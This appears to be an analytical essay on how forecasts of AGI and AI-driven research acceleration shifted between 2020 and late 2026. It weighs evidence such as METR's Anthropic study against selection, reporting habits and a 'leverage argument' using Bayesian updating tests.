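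The chart shows which way forecasts moved more reliably than how far they moved. Its maker rounded the date of each forecast to one of four (2023 or before, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026) and had to guess some of the 80% ranges. The maker also treated a "superhuman coder" and AI that can do 99% of remote work as roughly the same milestone, although Lifland allowed a year between superhuman coding and AGI in his April 2025 forecast.

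### Two Metaculus questions

Two accounts of how Metaculus forecasts changed seem incompatible. A graph by 80,000 Hours, which Ord reproduced for Forethought, shows the average time until AGI falling from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. In the other account, the forecast was 2032 in August 2020, rose to 2047 by October 2021 and fell to 2036 by April 2022.

Metaculus has two main AGI questions. In the easier one, forecasters predict when a single "weakly general" system will pass four tests. It must work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on school-leavers' mathematics, learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from under 100 hours of play, and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human. For the harder question, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, score highly on a broad knowledge test and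 on programming problems, and be able to assemble a model car with robotic hands.

The forecast that moved from 2032 to 2047 and back was for the easier question. A forecast of 2032 was only 12 years away in August 2020, so the forecast that fell from 50 years was almost certainly for the harder question.

| Date of forecast | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
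| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| April 2022 | 2036 | about a decade later |
| October 31, 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |

Forecasts on both questions moved later during 2021 and then sharply earlier, so a graph that compares only the first and last values misses the reversal. Part of the fall from 50 years to 5 also comes from the passage of time. A forecast fixed at 2070 would have been 50 years away in 2020 and 45 in 2025, so the forecast date itself moved earlier by about 40 years.

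The measured speed of the fall depends heavily on the starting date. In 2023, someone fitted a straight line to the full history of the harder question and found that the forecast date had moved earlier by about 5.5 years per calendar year. Extending that line gave an AGI date of October 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts made since the start of 2022 gave October 31, 2023.

The group of forecasters also changed. The number of people forecasting on the easier question rose from 284 to 354 in about a month around April 2022.

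Neither question is about transformative AI in Cotra's sense, which is defined by AI's effect on the world. A commenter warned in April 2022 that AI had already almost solved the four easier tasks, and that a system able to do them all still couldn't automate all human work. The harder question, though, could stay open even after transformative AI arrives, because AI might transform science and the economy before any robot can assemble a model car.

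### Machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at the leading machine-learning conferences. Its main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another version is when people could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. Each researcher answers only some of the questions.

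| Year of survey | Researchers taking part | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers' median for the task question barely changed over six years, then shifted earlier by 12 years in one year. Two surveys by other groups during those six years, in 2018 and 2019, had medians of 2068 and 2060 for similar milestones. Lifland's median had already shifted earlier by ten years between 2021 and July 2022.

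The wording of a question affects these forecasts more than the year it is asked. In 2023, researchers predicted that the automation of every occupation would come 69 years after the automation of every task, though a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job made up of those tasks. Comparing a forecast about tasks with one about occupations can therefore make timelines appear to shift by decades in either direction.

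Combining the answers to both versions gives about a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. These combined figures leave out most of the disagreement among researchers. A quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

### Superforecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting risks to humanity. They argued in teams and stopped updating their forecasts on October 31. Between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute surveyed them again with different questions about AGI. Hadshar and the institute summarized the results.

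| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom says AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| He says so by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| He says so by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| Median year for a system that passes four tests | 2060 | 2046 |
| AI can cheaply replace human labor, or has a comparable effect, by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| World output beats its previous record by over 15% in a year, by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |

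The samples are smaller than the size of the tournament suggests. The questions about Bostrom drew answers from 27 to 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts, five of whom specialized in AI. For the four tests, the numbers were 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts. The last two rows come from the later survey, which 78 superforecasters and nearly 60 experts answered, but it offered no reward for accuracy and had no team discussion.

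The four tests allow an unusually direct comparison with Metaculus, because three of them closely match those in Metaculus's harder question. The fourth replaces the model car with Montezuma's Revenge, probably an easier test. On the same day in October 2022, the superforecasters' median was 2060 and Metaculus's was 2040. The superforecasters were very unsure, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120.

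The superforecasters took AGI seriously, but their probabilities depended heavily on the milestone. They gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would recognize AGI by 2050, but only a 13% chance that AI would be able to replace human labor or have a comparable effect by 2070. They gave explosive economic growth less than a 4% chance. Someone could quote any of these figures as the superforecasters' view of AI timelines.

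Hadshar and the institute also put some of the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model, keeping her estimate of how much computation transformative AI would need. The model then gave about a 20% chance that a developer could afford that much computation by 2050, compared with 46% using her own 2020 inputs. For 2030, it gave 3%, compared with 8%.

Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, disagreed with the tournament's superforecasters. In January 2023, it gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and 63% by 2050. It defined AGI as a system that could pass a demanding Turing test against a very able human with access to experts.

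These answers were given too close together to show how superforecasters' views changed later. In October 2026, Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts had, but this finding is about their predictions of particular results, not when they expected AGI.

### The revisions of 2026

In its 2026 forecasts, the *AI 2027* team focused more on the automation of AI research than on AGI. Its main milestone at first was an "automated coder", reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the table, the dates in brackets run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

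| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | – | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | – | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |

In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were only about two years apart, but their 90th percentiles were 40 years apart because Lifland thought a very long delay was much more likely.

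Those figures come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which also gives a simple way to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. The method starts from how much AI speeds up software engineers and assumes that the excess over their normal speed doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo thought that engineers worked at twice their normal speed, that the excess doubled every five months, and that engineers would work at 20 times normal speed with an automated coder. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. His final median was earlier because he also used a fuller model and other methods.

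Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would move the simple estimate to November 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the speed-up was growing more slowly. That choice made his date in this calculation about six months later.

The August update also made forecasts from then on conditional on AI advancing as fast as was technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that this hadn't been clear before, and that some of the forecasters had already been assuming it. So part of any shift between April and August may come from the new condition.

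In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which is a harder milestone than an automated coder. Lifland's median for an automated coder had been January 2030 in August, so his median for a superhuman AI researcher must have moved at least two years earlier in three months. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's forecast for roughly this milestone, as Ord described it in March, peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

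Others made similarly large revisions that month. Mowshowitz reported that Christiano, one of the people forum users had deferred to most often in 2022, now thought an AI takeover might be possible within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had earlier given a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar work. On November 13, he said he now expected superintelligence, a more demanding milestone, by 2030.

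The later forecasts on record moved less. In an interview recorded on July 2, 2026, Ord still gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with a range as wide as in March. The interview took place four months before METR's report on Anthropic, so it doesn't show how he responded to the report. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had previously given a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, which Ord used as an example of long timelines. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, has pointed out, however, that before ChatGPT "short" could mean 10 to 20 years. In a debate on November 27, 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

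## Whether the evidence accounts for the change

From 2021 to April 2025, every change in Lifland's median date for AGI made it earlier. Rational forecasters can produce runs like this, but the pattern is still a reason for suspicion. A forecaster who can tell that next year's date will be earlier should move it now, so people who keep moving the same way may be updating too slowly or responding to something other than evidence.

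### What rational updating permits

A person's credence today must equal the average of the credences they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 30% who is certain they will be at 40% next month should already be at 40%.

Gregory Lewis pointed out on the EA Forum that this rule constrains only the average. In his example, a forecaster gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election, and would rise to 63% on good news or fall to 54% on bad news. The average stays at 60% if good news is twice as likely as bad, so the forecaster will move up two times out of three. If Macron goes on to win, the record will probably show a string of small rises. A commenter replied that such strings are still some evidence of slow updating. He or she guessed that people on Metaculus who update too slowly were about twice as likely to produce them as people who update correctly,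 but admitted making that ratio up.

Forecasts for questions with a deadline change as time passes, even without other evidence. If AI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, it has a 65% chance of arriving within ten years. After one year without it, nine years remain and the chance is 61%. Over that first year, the forecast therefore has a 90% chance of falling by about four points and a 10% chance of rising to 100%. The median arrival date also moves a year later with every year that passes without AI.

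For someone who thinks early AI is unlikely, then, the usual drift is toward later dates. A person who gave it 10% in 2020 and gives it 60% now can't put the change down to the passage of time, and must have met evidence they did not expect. (Strictly, the rule covers probabilities and average dates. It doesn't cover medians, which make up most of the record.)

The rule also limits how often large rises can happen. The probability that a credence of p ever rises to a higher value q should be at most p/q. This is because the average of a forecaster's possible final credences is still p even if they stop updating when their credence reaches q. If they reach q with probability r, those cases contribute r × q to the average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero, so r × q is at most p.

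A credence of 10% should therefore reach 50% at most one time in five. In 2022, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say AGI exists by 2030. If they were updating rationally, they had at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 50%. Samotsvety gave 31% for AGI by 2030, using its own definition, so its chance of reaching 50% could be as high as 62%. When a credence does climb from 1% to 50%, the 1% may have been the mistake just as easily as the 50%.

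### A test for too much movement

Someone who changes their mind a lot should usually end up more certain. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turns this intuition into a statistical test. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the credence, and it is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

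In the proof for a single step, a credence moves from p to a new value P, whose average is p. The average of (P − p)² is then the average of P² minus p². The average fall in uncertainty is (p − p²) minus the average of (P − P²). Since P averages to p, this also equals the average of P² minus p².

An invented forecaster's credence in AGI by 2035 goes from 20% to 35%, 30%, 50%, 45% and finally 60%. The squared changes are 0.0225, 0.0025, 0.04, 0.0025 and 0.0225, so total movement is 0.09. Uncertainty starts at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and ends at 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the reduction is −0.08. Movement exceeds uncertainty reduction by 0.17.

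This forecaster may still have done nothing wrong, because every path from 20% to 60% has an excess. A single jump would have an even larger one, 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24. But a rational forecaster at 20% might have had a one-in-three chance of jumping to 60% and a two-in-three chance of dropping to zero. The drop has a movement of 0.04 and removes 0.16 of uncertainty, for an excess of −0.12. Weighted by their probabilities, the two excesses average to zero. The test can find a fault only in the average over many paths, and for AI, the paths that would offset this one may not have happened.

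Adding forecasters doesn't solve this if they are all forecasting the same event. If a hundred people read the same news and followed the path above, their average excess would be 0.17, but an observer would learn little more from it than from one person's path, because they all saw the same surprises. A proper test of people who forecast AI would require their credences on many unrelated questions.

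Careless answers also inflate the measured movement. If each stated credence includes a random error with variance σ², the errors add 2σ² on average to the movement at each step. This result comes from Augenblick and Rabin, and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses it to test the beliefs of AI agents. With a typical error of five percentage points, the errors add 0.025 over five steps, more than a quarter of the movement in the invented path. Errors of that size are plausible in this field. Metaculus's forecast for general AI went from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 two months later, then back to March 2038.

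Even if the evidence clearly failed to account for the change, that would not show that the leverage argument caused it. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Much AI news is weak evidence, such as a product launch or one more benchmark score, so forecasters might revise their timelines too much even if they have no view on which scenarios deserve effort.

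### What each explanation would lead one to expect

Without a formal test, the best available check is to ask who should have moved, and when, if a given explanation were right.

| Explanation | Who should move | When |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about AI | Anyone who follows the evidence, whatever their priorities | Earlier after surprisingly fast progress, later after surprisingly slow progress |
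| The leverage argument | Mainly people who accept it | After they accept it, whatever the news |
| Selection | No individual, only group averages | As people join and leave |
| Reporting | No individual, only published figures | When people change what they publish |

Machine-learning researchers are the best comparison group, since few of them have any stake in how AI safety workers divide their effort. Their median estimate for when machines could do every task moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as did Lifland's median for AGI between mid-2022 and January 2024. Lifland cut the expected wait in half, while the researchers cut theirs by about a third. The milestones differ, and so did the researchers who answered the two surveys, so the match in years is partly luck. Still, both medians moved earlier, and the leverage argument probably doesn't explain the researchers'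 shift, since most of them had probably never heard of it.

The release of ChatGPT, which came between the two surveys, could explain the change. It was evidence about AI, but it also made AI a fashionable subject, so researchers who changed their estimates may have been responding to the excitement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that three measures of ability accelerated a little later, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A fourth measure, based on coding tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, did not.

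Superforecasters would make a good second group, but nobody has published a later round of their timelines. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent progress the most. According to Todd, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and a reader who treated their six-month predictions as predictions for the next six to 18 months would have done pretty well. The people furthest from the leverage argument therefore made some of the worst forecasts over those 18 months, whereas one would expect them to have made the best if the argument had pulled its supporters away from the evidence.

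### Whether forecasts moved later on bad news

Forecasts should lengthen when AI falls short of expectations, and in 2025 several did, including those of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic. Kokotajlo had been thinking about the leverage argument since at least 2020, yet he lengthened his median forecast by more than two years in nine months. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that the argument drives beliefs. A weaker version, which nobody has tested, is still possible: the argument may only make people slower to lengthen their forecasts than to shorten them.

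Todd's timeline became shorter in the same year. The same evidence can move people in opposite directions if they started with different expectations. If progress is fast, but not fast enough for AI to take over nearly all coding by early 2027, someone who expected that to happen should lengthen their timeline, while someone who expected slow progress should shorten theirs. Evidence can therefore bring forecasters closer together, as happened with Kokotajlo and Lifland between 2021 and April 2025.

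### Whether people moved after adopting the argument

If the leverage argument shortened timelines, people who accepted it should have shortened theirs more than others did, and should have done so after accepting it. The record has very few dated cases. Cotton-Barratt accepted a version of the argument in 2015 while treating early AI as unlikely, but has no series of later forecasts to check. Kokotajlo had already shortened his forecast when he asked about leverage in November 2020. Over the next two years he moved it earlier by about three more years, a small change compared with Lifland's 29. But Kokotajlo's date was only eight years away, so it had less room to move.

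If something other than evidence inflates a forecaster's expectations, events should usually fall short of them. In March 2026, Greenblatt gave leverage as a reason to focus on short timelines. Yet he had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and METR's November estimate was well above that range.

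The forecasts in *AI 2027* have proved both too early and too late. In April 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. By November, its members thought that the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. A consistent bias toward early dates would not produce errors in both directions, though a small bias could easily go unnoticed among errors this large.

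### The reasons forecasters gave

Forecasters' own explanations are weak evidence of why their timelines changed, because people don't always know why they changed their minds. These explanations are more useful when they include numbers that someone else can check.

Cotra's revision in early 2026 is a good example of a change that followed new evidence. On January 14, she guessed that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best model at the time managed tasks of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model could manage about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. METR's estimate was very rough, with a 95% range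 of 5.3 to 66 hours, so on its own it could hardly rule out that the new model was no better than the last one. But she had stated her forecast in advance, and the estimate suggested faster progress than she had expected, so it should have moved her.

Kokotajlo and Lifland gave mostly reasons of this sort for moving their forecasts earlier that April. They had expected the length of task AI could handle to double every 5.5 months. After new measurements, Kokotajlo changed his estimate to 4 months and Lifland changed his to 4.5. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had also reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion within nine months of its release.

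Other reasons relied more on judgment. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a human three years, with an 80% success rate. He cut this to one year because the latest Claude model impressed him. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, this change brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total revision. The two forecasters also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated research was coming soon, though these researchers have a commercial interest in the answer. If anything besides evidence was shortening the forecasts, it would be hardest to detect in judgments like these, but nothing in the forecasters' explanation connects them to leverage.

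In their next revision, in August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their timelines had become only slightly shorter, although they had better models and more data. A group under constant pressure toward early dates might have used the new methods to shorten its timelines more.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The largest revisions came in November 2026, and most people who made them cited the same source, a METR study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining results from released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. It was confident that faster growth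 in computing power didn't explain the change, but only tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models brought the estimate down to 1.4. The public could not check the rest of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative, and that much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

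Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone. (Eighty percent of a doubling, in proportional terms, is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7.) In August, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive.

They then kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because the speed-up grew more slowly in the futures that remained. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates in the second half of 2027, and one based on employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Anyone who accepts METR's estimate and any of these methods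 will get an early date without relying on the leverage argument.

A person who starts with a 4% credence, or odds of 1 to 24, should reach even odds only if METR's findings are 24 times as likely in a world with that much acceleration as in a world without it. If the findings are five times as likely, the credence should rise to about 17%. With the lower estimate of 1.4 for overall acceleration, the same calculation as before gives an AI contribution of about 1.3, which is at the top of Greenblatt's expected range and not very surprising.

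Readers who went further than the public figures allow were deferring to METR, which had seen the redacted evidence. This was reasonable, but it means that many of the November revisions rest on one team's judgment. Cotra, who had joined METR but hadn't worked on the study or seen the unredacted version, called it the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argued that AI must speed up researchers by far more than two times to double overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power. Her rough estimate was ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff reported informally. She thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help or comments, so her agreement with them is not fully independent either.

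### Whether people should have moved sooner

Mowshowitz was surprised that the report surprised anyone. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times, and its staff had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. On this view, the people who updated in November should have done so earlier. Mowshowitz also worried that some were overreacting by expecting superintelligence in 2027.

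Both could be true of different people. If the evidence was available by September, it doesn't fully explain why the jump came in November. But a company's account of its own progress deserves less trust than an outside evaluator's, so waiting for METR was defensible. METR also thought, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Forecasters outside the company barely changed their forecasts in August because they couldn't see what METR later saw. The delay fits a response to evidence better than a standing preference for early dates, which could have shifted forecasts without a report.

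Two weeks after Lifland and colleagues revised their timelines, OpenAI released figures for how well 13 of its models predicted unseen code after pretraining but before any further training. This additional evidence can't have caused the revision, because it came later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the models' prediction error had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

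The LessWrong user gw (2026) objected in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training, and that a model from around March 2026 combined two years of delayed research. If so, part of the steep fall was catching up. The fall would still be real, but it would be a weaker reason to expect the new pace to last.

### Selection

People who expect AI soon have more reason to join the AI safety field, and people who expect it in a century may never consider it. This can skew a field's forecasts early without making any member's forecast wrong. Newcomers who expect early AI can also raise the field's average credence in it, even if nobody changes their mind. An outsider who defers to the field will then become more confident in early AI without any new evidence.

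A February 2026 survey of 59 leading people in AI safety and existential risk, taken before an invitation-only meeting, shows how unusual such a group's views can be. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025, was 2033, and the middle half of their answers fell between 2031 and 2036. In the 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, the middle half of the answers for full automation ran from about 2045 to after 2120. The 2026 survey came later and asked about an easier milestone, which accounts for some of this difference but surely not all of it. One critic complained that the organizers had chosen people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays by the central figures behind those ideas, and then reported that leading thinkers agreed. An organizer agreed that this effect was real but thought the critic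 overstated it.

The leverage argument could shift a field's average forecast through selection, without persuading anyone about dates. If people in a field say that early scenarios deserve most of its effort, those who expect late AI may conclude that the field has little use for them and go elsewhere. The average would move earlier, even though each remaining member could truthfully say that the argument had never affected their forecast. Selection is perhaps the most plausible way for the argument to have moved group averages, but it can't explain changes in one person's forecasts, such as Lifland's or Kokotajlo's.

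Another forum user gave selection as a reason to hold longer timelines. Kokotajlo agreed that it pushed his own community toward early dates, but he thought other biases pushed the wider world toward late ones, including a dislike of weird ideas, the fear of sounding like a crackpot and the wish to sound like a sober skeptic. He suspected these biases were stronger overall, but preferred to judge timelines by the arguments about AI rather than by guessing which bias was larger.

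His reply is about whether forecasts are too early or too late at a given time, and a constant bias can't explain why forecasts change. But the biases he listed probably did not stay constant. By 2024, after hundreds of millions of people had used a chatbot, early dates sounded far less strange than they had in 2019. Forecasters who had been holding back could then state, or even admit to themselves, a date they would once have avoided. Their forecasts would move by more than the new evidence supported, but might become more accurate, because the extra movement came from losing an old bias rather than gaining a new one.

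### What forecasters choose to report

Published numbers can also differ from beliefs. In a footnote to his March 2026 comment on short timelines, Greenblatt wrote that he usually states probabilities closer to the view he holds before deferring to others. He does this to avoid deference cascades, much like those that worried Ngo in 2021. After he defers, his distribution is a bit wider and its median somewhat later, so his published median is earlier than the one he would act on.

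He says the difference is small. Deferring to others also raises his probability for very short timelines, presumably because some of the people he talks to expect AI even sooner. Correcting for his habit would move the median later and slightly raise the chance of AI within a year or so. He added that he can't fully separate his own view from other people's, since he formed it by talking to many of them.

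If more forecasters have taken up this practice since Clarke recommended openness about deference in 2022, published forecasts would have moved earlier even if nobody's beliefs had changed. This would matter much only if the gap between the two views were large. Kokotajlo's 2021 poll suggested a gap in the same direction, but nobody seems to have measured how many years apart the two views are, or how many forecasters report each one.

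### The data that would settle it

No published survey has asked the same people, year after year, both how likely they think early AI is and how much of their effort they think it should get. Such a survey would show which answer changed first. If evidence was driving the change, the probability should rise before the share of effort, whereas if the leverage argument was driving it, the share of effort should rise first and the probability should follow even in years without much news. The survey would need a fixed milestone and date, and separate answers for each person's inside view and all-things-considered view. It should also ask when people first accepted the leverage argument, and continue to include those who leave the field.

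The February 2026 survey comes closest. Its 59 respondents answered questions about both their timelines and where resources should go. Those with a median of 2032 or earlier leaned toward spending more on the risk of AI takeover, and those with later medians leaned toward spending less. But the questions covered kinds of risk rather than early and late scenarios. And because respondents answered only once, the results can't show whether their timelines shaped their priorities or the reverse.

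An experiment could test more directly whether the leverage argument changes people's timelines. Researchers could have half of a group read the argument and the other half read an essay on something else, then ask everyone for their credence in AI by a certain date. If answers have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, about 250 people in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of five points. A null result would rule out a large immediate effect on readers like these, but it would be much weaker evidence about people who have heard the argument from colleagues for ten years.
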